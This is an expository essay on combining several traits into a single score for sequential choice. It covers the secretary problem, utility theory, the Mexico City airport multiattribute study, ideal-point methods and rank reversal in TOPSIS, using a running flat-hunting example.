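# Reducing several traits to one quality score in sequential choice

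## Choosing one option at a time when options differ on several traits

In sequential choice, options appear one after another, and the chooser must decide at each one whether to take it or go on. People look for flats this way, and employers often hire this way. Mathematicians and economists have studied the problem since the nineteenth century, and much of their work consists of stopping rules, which determine from the options seen so far whether to take the current one or continue.

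Most stopping rules work only if the options are already measured on one scale of quality, and real options seldom are. Flats, for example, differ in rent, size and noise, and the larger flat may well be the noisier one. Each dimension on which options differ is called a trait (or an attribute, criterion or objective). Before using a stopping rule, the chooser has to combine the trait values into a single score, where higher is better. This is called scalarisation. Common methods are a weighted sum, which adds up the traits with a fixed weight on each, and a measure of how close the option comes to an imagined ideal. Any faults in the method affect every later decision to stop or continue.

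When to stop searching also depends heavily on recall, the possibility of going back to an option passed over earlier. Without recall, a flat that has been turned down is lost. If recall is certain and looking takes no time, effort or money, the chooser can see every option before picking one, so there is hardly a stopping problem. Most real searches fall between these cases, because a flat turned down earlier may or may not still be available.

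### The secretary problem

The best-known stopping problem, the secretary problem, circulated among mathematicians in the 1950s and appeared in print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in February 1960. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) describes it with six assumptions. There is one job to fill. The employer knows the number of applicants, n. The applicants are interviewed in random order, with every order equally likely. The employer can rank all the applicants from best to worst without ties, and decides using only the relative ranks of those interviewed so far. The employer cannot call back a rejected applicant. The payoff is 1 for hiring the best applicant and 0 for hiring anyone else.

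The best policy is to pass over a first batch of p applicants, whatever their merits, and then hire the first one who beats everybody before. The chance of success takes only a few steps to work out. The applicant in place j is the best of all with probability 1/n. The employer will still be looking when that applicant arrives only if the best of the earlier j − 1 was in the batch, which has probability p/(j − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over every place after the batch gives

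$$\frac{p}{n}\sum_{k=p}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

If the employer passes over the first of three applicants, the chance of hiring the best one is 1/3 × (1 + 1/2) = 1/2, compared with 1/3 for hiring at random. For large n, this chance approaches −x ln x, where x is the share of applicants passed over. It is largest at x = 1/e, about 0.37, where it also equals 1/e. So the employer does best by passing over roughly n/e applicants, and then hires the best one about 37 per cent of the time, even with a million applicants.

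An employer who sees actual values and knows their distribution can do better. The chance of getting the best approaches about 58 per cent as the number of options grows. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2017) gives the chances for short searches as 75 per cent with two options, 62.2 per cent with seven and just under 60 per cent with fifteen. The employer sets a high standard from the start and lowers it as the options run out, without first passing over a batch. With fifteen left, the employer accepts only a value in about the top 6 per cent; with two left, any value above the median is enough, as long as it beats everything seen earlier. In the paper's online experiment, 6,537 people played a version with boxes of money. They did not know the distribution at first, but came close to the best possible play over a few repeated games.

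All of this depends on the fourth assumption, that a single ranking exists, and Ferguson's historical example shows how strong that assumption is. After his first wife died in 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler spent nearly two years considering eleven candidates for a second marriage. The fifth attracted him strongly, but his friends, worried by her lack of rank, wealth, parentage and dowry, persuaded him to propose to the fourth instead. She refused because he had waited too long. He eventually married the fifth, and wrote that her education would have to take the place of a dowry.

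Kepler's result fits the secretary rule, which for eleven candidates is to pass over four and start choosing at the fifth. But he struggled mainly with how to weigh traits. He and his friends had the same facts about the same woman but disagreed about how much a dowry counts against an education, and no stopping rule could have settled that.

### Three flats

For example, someone choosing a flat visits three in the order A, B, C, and marks each out of ten for space and for quiet.

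| Flat | Space | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *The Pareto Secretary Problem*, use this definition for a hiring committee that compares candidates on education and experience but has no common scale for the two. None of the three flats dominates another, because A has the most space and the least quiet, C has the least space and the most quiet, and B is in between on both. All three are therefore undominated, or Pareto-optimal.

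A chooser who used dominance alone could not choose between the flats. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes dominance as a unanimity rule, under which one option counts as at least as good as another only if every criterion agrees. The resulting comparisons never contradict one another, but the rule cannot rank two options when the criteria disagree, as they do for every pair of flats.

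Majority voting among the traits does not always produce a score either. Suppose three flats rank A, B, C from best to worst on one trait, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. A then beats B on two of the three traits, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No scores can match these results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. To get a score, the chooser has to decide how much quiet makes up for how little space, which the traits themselves do not determine.

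### When a score exists

Economists start from two conditions that a chooser's preferences must meet for a score to represent them. Preferences are complete if, for any options x and y, the chooser finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. They are transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.

For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough for a score to exist, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by constructing one. They give 1 to the worst option (or to several, if they tie), remove it, give 2 to the worst of the rest, and continue until no options are left. If a chooser ranks A above B and B above C, then A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1.

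Traits such as rent or floor area vary smoothly, so there are infinitely many possible options and the counting procedure cannot be used. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that a score still exists whenever preferences over lists of trait values are continuous as well as complete and transitive. Preferences are continuous if, whenever the chooser prefers x to y, they also prefer any option close enough to x over any option close enough to y. Small enough changes to either option therefore never reverse a strict preference. Debreu's theorem gives no formula for the score and does not imply that it is a weighted sum.

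Lexicographic preferences are the standard example of preferences that no score can represent. The chooser compares flats by space and considers quiet only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. These preferences are complete and transitive but not continuous. A flat with space 5 and quiet 10 beats one with space 5 and quiet 0, but it loses if its space is even slightly smaller.

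Debreu argued that no score can represent these preferences. Among flats with the same amount of space, the quietest beats the noisiest, so there must be a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels of space cannot overlap, because every flat with more space beats every flat with less. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of space would have its own fraction. But space can take any real value between 0 and 10, and there are more of these values than there are fractions, so no such score is possible.

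The impossibility arises only when the traits are marked on a continuous scale, so it matters less to a flat hunter than to a theorist. If the marks are whole numbers out of ten, the score 11 × space + quiet reproduces the lexicographic order exactly, because one extra mark of space outweighs all ten marks of quiet. It gives A 102, B 71 and C 21.

Completeness and transitivity are more contentious in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a hard case for completeness, since it is unclear whether anyone should be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the chooser must do something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement about which option is better, and a person may not have one. A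 flat hunter who signs for B because the agent is waiting has chosen B but has not necessarily judged it better than A.

Differences on several traits pose a challenge to transitivity. Someone comparing cars might judge one pair by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and end up preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. The philosopher John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by definition, so such a circle is always a mistake or a sign that someone has described the options incompletely. A practical argument against circular preferences is that a person who has them will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will own the original option and have less money.

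Circular preferences are common. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire about nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price, with a question for each of the 36 pairs. Of about 1,300 respondents, only 15 per cent gave answers that never violated transitivity. A quarter of respondents violated it when comparing three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The questionnaire is long and tiring, and people who notice their own circular preferences tend to be embarrassed and correct them. The results therefore do not rule out that people would have a stable score after reflection, but they suggest that many have no such score ready when they start to compare.

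A fixed score also implies independence from irrelevant options, which means that the order of two options stays the same when a third is added or removed. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a well-known apparent counterexample in 1957. A diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak tartare, but picks the steak when the menu also has frog legs. The switch makes sense if the diner takes frog legs as the sign of a skilled cook, because the steak is then a better dish at this restaurant than at one without them.

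Something similar can happen to anyone who views options one at a time, because each flat also gives information about the market. A chooser who sees C may learn that very quiet flats are available and so search for longer. This does not violate independence, which would require seeing C to reverse the chooser's ranking of A and B.

### Why an order is not enough for stopping

Suppose a score exists and the chooser ranks flat A above B and B above C. The chooser is offered B and cannot return to it after rejecting it. Only one other flat remains, and it is equally likely to be A or C. Should the chooser take B?

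Suppose the scores are A 10, B 6 and C 0. Waiting is equally likely to bring 10 or 0, so it is worth 5 on average, and the chooser should take B. If B scores 4 instead, the order of the options is the same, but the chooser should pass on B and wait.

An ordinal score represents only the order of the options, so any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally good ordinal score. Squaring 10, 6 and 0 gives 100, 36 and 0, which are in the same order, but waiting is now worth 50 against 36 for B. The decision flips, so an ordinal score can't settle it. A cardinal score also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options. It can be changed only by multiplying by a positive constant or adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and neither change can flip the decision. Debreu's theorem, like the counting procedure for finite lists, gives only an ordinal score,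 but this chooser needs a cardinal one.

The usual way to get the gaps, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with holiday destinations, and it works the same way for flats. Suppose C scores 0 and A scores 10. B's score then depends on the chance of A at which the chooser would be indifferent between having B for sure and a gamble between A and C. B scores 6 if that chance is 60 per cent and 4 if it is 40 per cent. Waiting for the last flat is a gamble of this kind, with a one-half chance of A. Deciding whether to stop at B therefore requires knowing, at least roughly, how the chooser feels about risking C to get A.

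The secretary problem needs only ranks because its sixth assumption sets the payoff at 1 for choosing the best applicant and 0 for choosing any other. This payoff is already a cardinal score, and a very odd one, because the second-best applicant is worth no more than the worst. A flat hunter with those preferences would score A at 1 and both B and C at 0, and would always wait. Ferguson reserves the name "secretary problem" for cases where the payoff depends only on relative ranks, and treats payoffs based on value as a separate family.

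That family goes back to a puzzle the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A player draws a ticket from a lottery whose prizes are known, then either keeps it or draws again from the remaining tickets, up to a fixed number of draws. With tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds and two draws allowed, the player should keep a 3 or a 4 and otherwise draw again, which wins about £3.17 on average. The best rule may change if the prizes change in value, even if their order stays the same.

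Being able to return to earlier options, known as recall, makes the problem easier but does not remove it. Dean's *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1* describes a search where the chooser can always go back to the best option so far but pays a fixed cost for each new look. The chooser should stop at any option that scores above the reservation value, which is the score at which the average improvement from one more look equals its cost.

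If B scores 6, one more viewing has a half chance of improving the score by 4 and otherwise gains nothing, so its expected gain is 2. If B scores 4, the expected gain is 3. When a viewing costs 2.5, the chooser stops in the first case and views another flat in the second, even though the flats again rank in the same order in both. The ranking alone determines the choice only when viewing another flat and going back to an earlier one are both free.

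Even when a score clearly exists, including the sizes of the gaps between options, a chooser may have trouble working it out. Dean also reports an experiment in which the options were sums spelled out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", each worth its total in money, so the best option was beyond dispute. Subjects missed it 7 per cent of the time with ten short sums and 65 per cent of the time with forty longer ones. Choosing a flat is harder, because the chooser has to decide how much space to give up for quiet as well as do the arithmetic.

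Reducing several traits to one number raises three questions. Do the chooser's actual preferences allow such a score? If so, can the chooser or anyone else find it? And is knowing the score enough to decide when to stop?

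## Building one utility from six objectives: the Mexico City airport study

In the summer of 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works was preparing advice for the President on how to develop Mexico City's airports over the rest of the century. Richard de Neufville, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa helped as consultants. They worked in decision analysis, which breaks a choice into its possible consequences, the probability of each, and the chooser's preferences among them. In *Airport Development for Mexico City*, a chapter of their textbook first published in 1976, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) put the consultants' share of the work at 50 man-days. The score they helped to build is cardinal, so a stopping rule could use it.

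The two possible sites were the existing airport at Texcoco, which the city had grown around, and Zumpango, forty kilometres to the north. The first model, which Keeney explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), compared ways of dividing the traffic between them. International, domestic, general and military aircraft could each use either site, which gives sixteen arrangements. The arrangement could differ in 1975, 1985 and 1995, so there were 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, conceivable plans.

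The analysts judged each plan on six traits: cost, capacity, access time, safety, the number of people construction would displace, and noise. No plan could do best on all of them. An airport close to the city is quick to reach but exposes more people to noise.

Nobody could forecast these effects exactly, so *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes probability distributions for the six traits as well as a utility function over them. A utility function here is a cardinal score for which the best gamble is the one with the highest average score.

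*Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) compares a plan that is certain to kill half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all or none. Both plans kill half the fish on average, but most people prefer the certain loss. Averaging the traits themselves would miss this preference. A utility function can represent it by scoring the loss of half the fish more than halfway up the scale from losing all to losing none.

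### Conditions for a simple formula

For a single trait, an analyst can find the scores by asking about gambles, as with the flats. Baecher, Gros and McCusker (1975) use an even chance of $10,000 or nothing in *Balancing Apples and Oranges*. If someone is indifferent between that gamble and, say, a sure $4,000, then that person's utility for $4,000 is halfway between their utilities for nothing and $10,000.

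Six traits together are much harder to assess, because ten levels on each give a million combinations, more than any official could answer questions about. Debreu's theorem doesn't help, because it gives no formula. Keeney avoided this problem by looking for regularities in the chooser's preferences that imply that the utility function has a simple form.

One such regularity is preferential independence. Two traits are preferentially independent of the rest if the chooser's trade-offs between them stay the same whatever levels the other traits are fixed at. Suppose someone would pay £100 a month more for a flat with a larger balcony on a quiet street, but nothing extra for the same balcony beside a motorway. Then rent and balcony size are not preferentially independent of street noise.

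A trait is utility independent of the others if the chooser's preferences among gambles on that trait alone don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. Keeney helped to assess the preferences of a deputy fire chief in New York, where the standard response to an alarm was three engines and two ladder trucks, each with its own response time. A hypothetical chief might break this condition by accepting an even chance that the second engine takes three minutes or eleven when the first is two minutes away, but insisting on a certain seven minutes for the second when the first is late. He always wants the second engine sooner, but his attitude to risk about its response time depends on the first engine's.

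Additive independence, which Baecher and colleagues call value independence, is stricter. The chooser's preferences among gambles must depend only on the chances for each trait separately, and never on which results come together. Imagine two gambles on a flat, each settled by a coin toss:

- The first gives either 9 for both space and quiet, or 1 for both.
- The second gives either 9 for space and 1 for quiet, or 1 for space and 9 for quiet.

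Both gambles offer an even chance of 9 or 1 on each trait, so a chooser who meets the condition must be indifferent between them. Someone who wants at least one good feature for certain would take the second gamble, and someone who cannot enjoy a large flat unless it is quiet would take the first, so neither has an additive utility.

Keeney's main theorem covers three or more traits. It requires one trait that is utility independent of all the others, and each pair containing that trait must be preferentially independent of the remaining traits. The utility U must then take one of two forms. The additive form is

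$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i u_i$$

and the multiplicative form is

$$1 + kU = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + k\,k_i u_i)$$

Each uᵢ is the utility of trait i alone, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and each kᵢ is a constant between 0 and 1. With only two traits, the theorem asks that each be utility independent of the other. If the constants add up to 1, the additive form applies. If they do not, the multiplicative form applies, and setting every trait to its best level gives an equation for k:

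$$1 + k = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + k\,k_i)$$

For two traits, the multiplicative form is U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k k₁k₂u₁u₂. The additive form lacks the last term. When k₁ + k₂ is more than 1, k is negative, and an improvement on one trait is worth less if the other is already good. When k₁ + k₂ is less than 1, k is positive, and the same improvement is worth more if the other trait is already good.

With either form, the analyst needs only six single-trait utility functions and six constants, rather than a separate utility for each of a million combinations. To check the conditions, the chooser has to weigh at most two traits against each other at a time and consider gambles in which only one trait varies.

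Analysts often skip the check. Baecher and colleagues reviewed methods for choosing where to build large facilities and found that analysts commonly used additive forms but rarely tried to justify them. One scheme for evaluating water projects used a weighted sum of 78 traits. Keeney thought the two forms might still be good approximations where the conditions fail slightly, and that an analyst could also use different functions for different ranges of the traits. With four or more traits, he saw no other practical choice.

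### The Director's constants

The six-trait utility function describes the preferences of one official, Mexico's Director of Airports. To find a constant, such as the one for capacity, an analyst usually describes a plan with the best capacity and the worst level of the other five traits. The analyst then asks what chance of getting the best level of all six traits, rather than the worst level of all six, would make a gamble exactly as good as the plan. In both forms of the function, the plan's utility is the constant for capacity and the gamble's utility is the chance of the best result, so the Director's answer is the constant.

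The published constants are 0.60 for capacity, 0.48 for cost, 0.35 for safety, 0.18 each for displacement and noise, and 0.10 for access time. They add up to 1.89, which rules out the additive form because it requires a sum of 1. The equation for k gives about −0.88. For a plan with the best cost and capacity and the worst of everything else, adding the two constants would give 1.08, more than the score of 1 for a plan that is best on all six traits. The multiplicative form subtracts about 0.25 and gives 0.83. For the Director, improving the other traits added less utility to a plan that was already cheap and spacious.

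### Weights and ranges

Each of these constants measures the value of moving a trait from the worst end of its scale to the best, so it depends on where the ends are as well as on how much the Director cared about the trait. The displacement scale ran from 250,000 people down to 2,500, and the noise scale from 1.5 million people down to 2,000. Equal constants for the two mean that the Director valued these whole improvements equally. On average, sparing one person from losing a home counted for as much as sparing about six people from noise. If the analysts had started the noise scale at 750,000 people, its constant should have fallen, even though the Director's views had not changed.

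A question such as "how important is noise?" therefore has no definite answer until the person asking specifies how much noise, but people tend to answer it anyway. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported in 1993 that people in their experiment did not adjust their weights enough when the range of a trait changed. In 1988 Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt had reported that splitting one trait into several raises its total weight. In 2022 Jafar Rezaei, Alireza Arab and Mohammadreza Mehregan studied people's tendency to spread weight too evenly across traits, and found that its strength depends on the method of questioning. The splitting effect is a particular worry for the airport list because safety, displacement and noise are all harms to people. If an analyst had listed a single trait called "harm", the same official might have given it less weight than those three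 traits received in total.

Keeney describes an experiment that offers some reassurance. Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They worked out a utility function for each pilot, then asked each one to choose the preferable situation in each of forty pairs. They considered the match between the functions and the choices satisfactory. But the pilots were judging something they did regularly, whereas few officials have ever had to choose between exposing a million people to noise and relocating a hundred thousand. Baecher and colleagues wondered whether answers to such questions reflect true preferences or passing whims.

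The problem of ranges is worse in sequential choice, because the range of the options seen so far keeps changing. Suppose a flat hunter puts a weight of 0.45 on space and 0.55 on quiet, and rescales each trait so that the worst flat seen so far gets 0 and the best gets 1. The first two flats are A, with 9 for space and 3 for quiet, and B, with 6 and 5. A is better on space and B on quiet, so A scores 0.45 and B 0.55. The hunter next sees C, with 1 for space and 10 for quiet. On the wider scales B scores about 0.44 and A still scores 0.45, so A now ranks above B although neither flat has changed.

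The hunter's mistake was keeping the same weights after the ranges changed. The range for quiet grew from 2 marks to 7 and the range for space from 3 marks to 8, so the weight on quiet should have risen. The simplest remedy is to fix both scales before the search begins.

### The flat that no weighted sum picks

Even with fixed scales and careful weights, a weighted sum of the marks can hide a good option. Let w be the weight on space and 1 − w the weight on quiet. The three flats then score

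- A: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w
- B: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w
- C: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

A and C tie when w is 7/15, or about 0.47. A wins above that, and C wins below it. B beats A only if w is less than 0.4 and beats C only if w is more than 0.5, so no choice of weights makes B the winner, although no other flat dominates it.

This happens because a weighted sum gives each extra mark for quiet the same value, whether it takes a flat from 3 to 4 or from 9 to 10. On a graph of space against quiet, B lies below the straight line from A to C. B scores 6 for space, where the line is at 5.625 for quiet, but B scores only 5 for quiet. If it scored 6 for quiet, B would win for some weights.

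Yet many sensible people would choose B. Someone who finds A too noisy to sleep in and C too small for a desk has good reason to take B, which is tolerable on both counts. One way to represent this preference is to multiply the marks, so that B wins with 30, against 27 for A and 10 for C. B's failure is therefore not an argument against having a score.

An additive score also picks B if the hunter first converts each mark to its logarithm, which makes the early marks count for more than the later ones. The example is therefore not an argument against adding. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) have a similar case, in which a product of two traits ranks options in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. The problem comes from scoring each trait along a straight line, which Keeney's additive form does not require, because each uᵢ can be a curve.

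Multiplying also has a weakness, because the ranking can depend on where a scale starts. If the hunter had marked quiet from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, the products would be 117 for A, 90 for B and 20 for C, and A would win. Adding 10 to every quiet mark would not change the order under a weighted sum. A plain product makes sense only if zero on either trait would make a flat worthless.

The form of the score also affects when to stop. Suppose the hunter is at B, cannot come back to it, and has one flat left to see, which is equally likely to be A or C. With equal weights, B scores 5.5 and the last flat scores 5.75 on average, so the hunter should go on. With the product, B scores 30 and the last flat scores 18.5 on average, so the hunter should take B.

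The product and the sum of logarithms rank the flats identically but give different gaps between the flats' scores, so they too can lead to different decisions about when to stop. To choose between them, the hunter has to answer questions about gambles, as the Director did.

### The second model

The airport analysts could score any plan on its six effects, but the scores did not settle what the government should do next. Baecher and colleagues write that the problem turned out to be a political one, about how far to commit to each of two rival sites and in what stages. The analysts built a second model to examine how the government might proceed. Keeney's list of its factors includes political effects, prestige, the flexibility to change policy later, and overall effectiveness, his 1973 term for the six traits combined. The entire first score thus became one factor among others that were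 harder to measure.

According to Sandford Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard, the ministry wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango. Raiffa recommended that the government improve the existing airport before committing to a new one. Keeney wrote in 1975 that the study had a major effect on the ministry's recommendations to the President, though he was unsure how much it influenced the final decision.

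Flexibility is an odd item to list beside prestige, because a utility function over outcomes can already account for it. Suppose a new airport would score 0.9 if traffic grows quickly and 0.3 if it does not, the two are equally likely, and an improved old airport would score 0.5 either way. Building now is worth 0.6 on average, which is better than staying at the old airport for good. But the government could also improve the old airport now and build the new one later if traffic grows. If the delay lowers the new airport's score from 0.9 to 0.8, this plan is worth the average of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.65. It beats building now without a separate score for flexibility, and adding one would count the same advantage twice.

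The first model missed this advantage if it scored only schedules fixed in advance. Later researchers included the possibility of waiting in the plans. Jacquillat and Sakhrani (2014), in *A Joint Planning, Management and Operations Framework for Airport Infrastructure*, start from Keeney and Raiffa's formulation and treat airport building as a series of irreversible investments, with planners learning more about demand between investments. *Value of Options in Airport Expansion* values new runways and terminals at the same Mexico City airport as options that planners may or may not use, depending on how traffic develops. In both, the stopping decision requires a forecast of what planners will learn by waiting as well as a score for each outcome.

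Political effects are harder to bring into the score, partly because the function described one official's preferences. Baecher and colleagues point out that nobody assessed the preferences of the groups that the airport would affect. In principle, a function Keeney proposed could include them. Its inputs are the utilities of the separate groups, so the decision-maker has to state how much one group should give up for another. That makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to supply the constants. De Neufville told his MIT students half a century after the study that he spoke of preferred projects, never the best one, because the people with a stake in a large system judge it by different criteria.

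The government expropriated land around Zumpango for a new airport in 1974, but according to Borins, local opposition kept it from building. President Vicente Fox's government revoked the expropriation in 2001. That August, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Fox was about to choose between a site at Texcoco, about 20 miles east of the city centre, and one at Tizayuca, 35 miles to the north. The governors of the two states had spent millions of dollars lobbying for the airport.

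Meanwhile the old airport grew to a capacity of nearly 40 million passengers a year, helped by better avionics and by pricing that discouraged flights at peak times. Borins takes this as support for Raiffa's advice. The growth shows that waiting was feasible, but a good outcome cannot confirm the Director's constants. Opposition to the new site also did as much as analysis to keep the old airport open. A later government began building a new airport at Texcoco, and its successor abandoned the project during construction. A civilian airport, Felipe Ángeles, opened at Zumpango in 2022.

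## Ranking options by distance from an ideal

The airport analysts built their score from trade-offs between traits, which people find hard to state. Some choosers find it easier to describe a perfect option and judge how close each real one comes to it. The ideal point is the combination of trait values a chooser would like best, even if no option has it. A distance score ranks an option higher the closer it is to the ideal point.

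### Coombs and unfolding

The American psychologist Clyde Coombs began to develop this idea in 1948. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher, explains that Coombs did not think psychologists could measure preferences as physicists measure length, by counting units. He wanted to start only from the order in which people rank things. In his model, people and options are all points in one space, and each person prefers whichever option is nearer to their ideal point.

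In the simplest case, the options lie on a single line. Suppose three election candidates stand on the left, in the centre and on the right, and each voter prefers candidates closer to their own ideal point on that line. No point is closer to both the left and right candidates than to the centre one, so no voter can rank the centre candidate last. This rules out two of the six possible rankings. The other four are single-peaked, meaning a voter's liking rises to one highest point along the line and falls on either side.

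If someone folded the line at a voter's ideal point, the candidates would lie in that voter's order of preference. Coombs worked in the opposite direction, recovering the line from many people's rankings, so he called the technique unfolding. It also recovers some information about relative distances. Suppose candidates P, Q, R and S stand in that order from left to right, and a voter ranks them R, Q, P, S. The voter prefers R to Q, so they stand to the right of the midpoint between Q and R. They also prefer P to S, so they stand to the left of the midpoint between P and S. The second midpoint must therefore lie further right than the first, which means the gap from R to S is wider than the gap from P to Q.

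One voter's ranking therefore shows which of two gaps is larger, without any questions about gambles. But the inference works only if everybody places the candidates on the same line, and Coombs needed rankings from many people to check this. A single flat hunter can't check it, because one ranking always fits some line.

The choice of traits also affects how well an ideal-point model fits. Coombs and his wife Lolagene, a demographer, studied how many sons and daughters people in many countries wanted. A model with ideal points for the number of children and the balance between the sexes fitted people's answers better than one with ideal points for the number of boys and the number of girls.

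Describing a family by its numbers of boys and girls gives the same information as describing it by its size and balance, but the distances from the ideal differ. Suppose a couple's ideal is two boys and two girls. A family with one of each and a family with three boys and one girl are both off by one boy and one girl, so they tie, whatever weights the couple puts on boys and girls. Measured by size and balance, the first family is balanced but two children short, while the second is the right size but has two more boys than girls. The couple can then prefer either, depending on how much they care about balance compared with size.

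### An ideal built from the options

Coombs inferred ideal points from people's choices. In the 1970s Milan Zeleny instead built the ideal from the available options, taking the best value that any of them has on each trait. He called it the displaced ideal because it moves when the options change.

Of the three flats from the earlier examples, the hunter first sees A, with 9 for space and 3 for quiet, and then B, with 6 for space and 5 for quiet. The best values so far are 9 and 5, so the ideal is (9, 5). A falls short of it by 2 on quiet and B by 3 on space, so A is nearer.

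The hunter then sees C, which scores 1 for space and 10 for quiet, so the ideal moves to (9, 10). A is now 7 from the ideal, and B is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8. Seeing C has made B nearer than A, although neither flat has changed and C itself is the farthest of the three, at 8. If the hunter rejected B because of the first comparison and cannot go back, the mistake is permanent.

Recall does not solve the problem. In each round of Zeleny's method, the chooser drops the options farthest from the ideal, finds the new ideal among those left and measures again. Here the hunter would drop C, the ideal would return to (9, 5), and A would be nearest again. B therefore leads only while C, which the hunter is about to drop, is still among the options. Zeleny treated the moving ideal as part of how people actually decide, and he may have been right, but a score that behaves this way violates independence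 from irrelevant options.

### TOPSIS step by step

Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon published the best-known distance method in 1981. They called it the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, or TOPSIS, and it uses a worst point as well as a best one. It has five steps:

1. Normalise each trait, so that rent in pounds and floor area in square metres become comparable. Hwang and Yoon divided each value by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the options' values on that trait.
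2. Multiply each normalised value by the weight of its trait.
3. Find the best and the worst weighted value on each trait. For a trait such as rent, the best value is the lowest.
4. Measure each option's straight-line distance to the best point, d⁺, and to the worst point, d⁻.
5. Compute the option's closeness, which runs from 0 at the worst point to 1 at the best:

$$C = \frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

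For flat A, the first step divides 9 by √(9² + 6² + 1²) to get 0.83 for space, and 3 by √(3² + 5² + 10²) to get 0.26 for quiet. With each trait weighted one half, the remaining steps give these results.

| Flat | Distance to best | Distance to worst | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.302 | 0.368 | 0.549 |
| B | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.490 |
| C | 0.368 | 0.302 | 0.451 |

A ranks first. But if the hunter runs the same calculation before seeing C, B ranks first, with a score of 0.553 to A's 0.447. Adding C again reverses the order of A and B, this time in A's favour.

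The direction changes because TOPSIS normalises the marks. With plain distances, C moved the target for quiet further away, which hurt A, the noisier flat. In TOPSIS, C also makes the divisor for quiet about twice as large. After normalisation, B's two-mark lead over A in quiet shrinks from 0.34 to 0.17, while A's lead in space stays at 0.28. The weights stay at one half although quiet now covers a much wider range, so the method automatically produces the error of keeping the same weights after the ranges change.

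### Rank reversal in published examples

Researchers call this rank reversal. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear first noted it in 1983 in another method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and Evangelos Triantaphyllou reported it in TOPSIS in 2000. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some form of it occurs in virtually every method for ranking options on several traits, and researchers still disagree about what it implies. A weighted sum on fixed scales avoids it, because each option's score depends only on that option's own marks.

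Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, adapt an example from Hwang and Yoon about choosing a fighter aircraft by speed, range and payload. The third and fourth of four aircraft were nearly level, with closeness scores of 0.3800 and 0.3776. They then added a fifth aircraft and gradually increased its range. When its range was about 20% longer than the best of the original four, the fourth aircraft overtook the third. The third had the longer range of the two, so it lost more when the scale for range stretched.

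The top-ranked option is harder to displace. Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, tried the same four aircraft with a different normalisation that gives the worst aircraft on each trait 0 and the best 1. The newcomer's range had to reach 2.6 times the previous best before the leading aircraft lost its place to one of the other three. A committee comparing similar machines will rarely see such an extreme newcomer. Someone searching one option at a time is more likely to meet one, because the first few options may cover little of the market. In the flat search, the best mark for quiet was 5 after two flats, and the third flat doubled it.

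The choice of normalisation also changed the ranking before any new aircraft was added. With the same data and equal weights, the third aircraft ranked above the fourth in the 2026 paper and below it in the 2024 paper.

Shih and colleagues also worked out when a new option that raises the best value on one trait can reverse the ranking of two existing options. They concluded that this can happen only if the higher-ranked option is better than the other on that trait, but it can also happen when it is not. A result that Szczęch and Susmaga (2025) use in *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* to compare TOPSIS with weighted sums explains why.

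They show that both distances depend only on the average of an option's trait values and on their spread, meaning their standard deviation. With equal weights and marks from 0 to 10, the distances per trait are

$$d^+ = \sqrt{(10 - \text{mean})^2 + \text{spread}^2} \qquad d^- = \sqrt{\text{mean}^2 + \text{spread}^2}$$

A higher average moves an option closer to the best point and farther from the worst, while a wider spread moves it farther from both. With the worst point fixed at (0, 0) and the best at (10, 10), comparing the three flats then gives three different winners.

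| Flat | Mean | Spread | Distance to best | Distance to worst | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 5.00 | 6.71 | 0.573 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.53 | 5.52 | 0.550 |
| C | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.36 | 7.11 | 0.528 |

B is nearest to the best point, C is farthest from the worst, and A has the highest closeness. Being near the best point favours flats that are even across traits, while being far from the worst favours lopsided ones.

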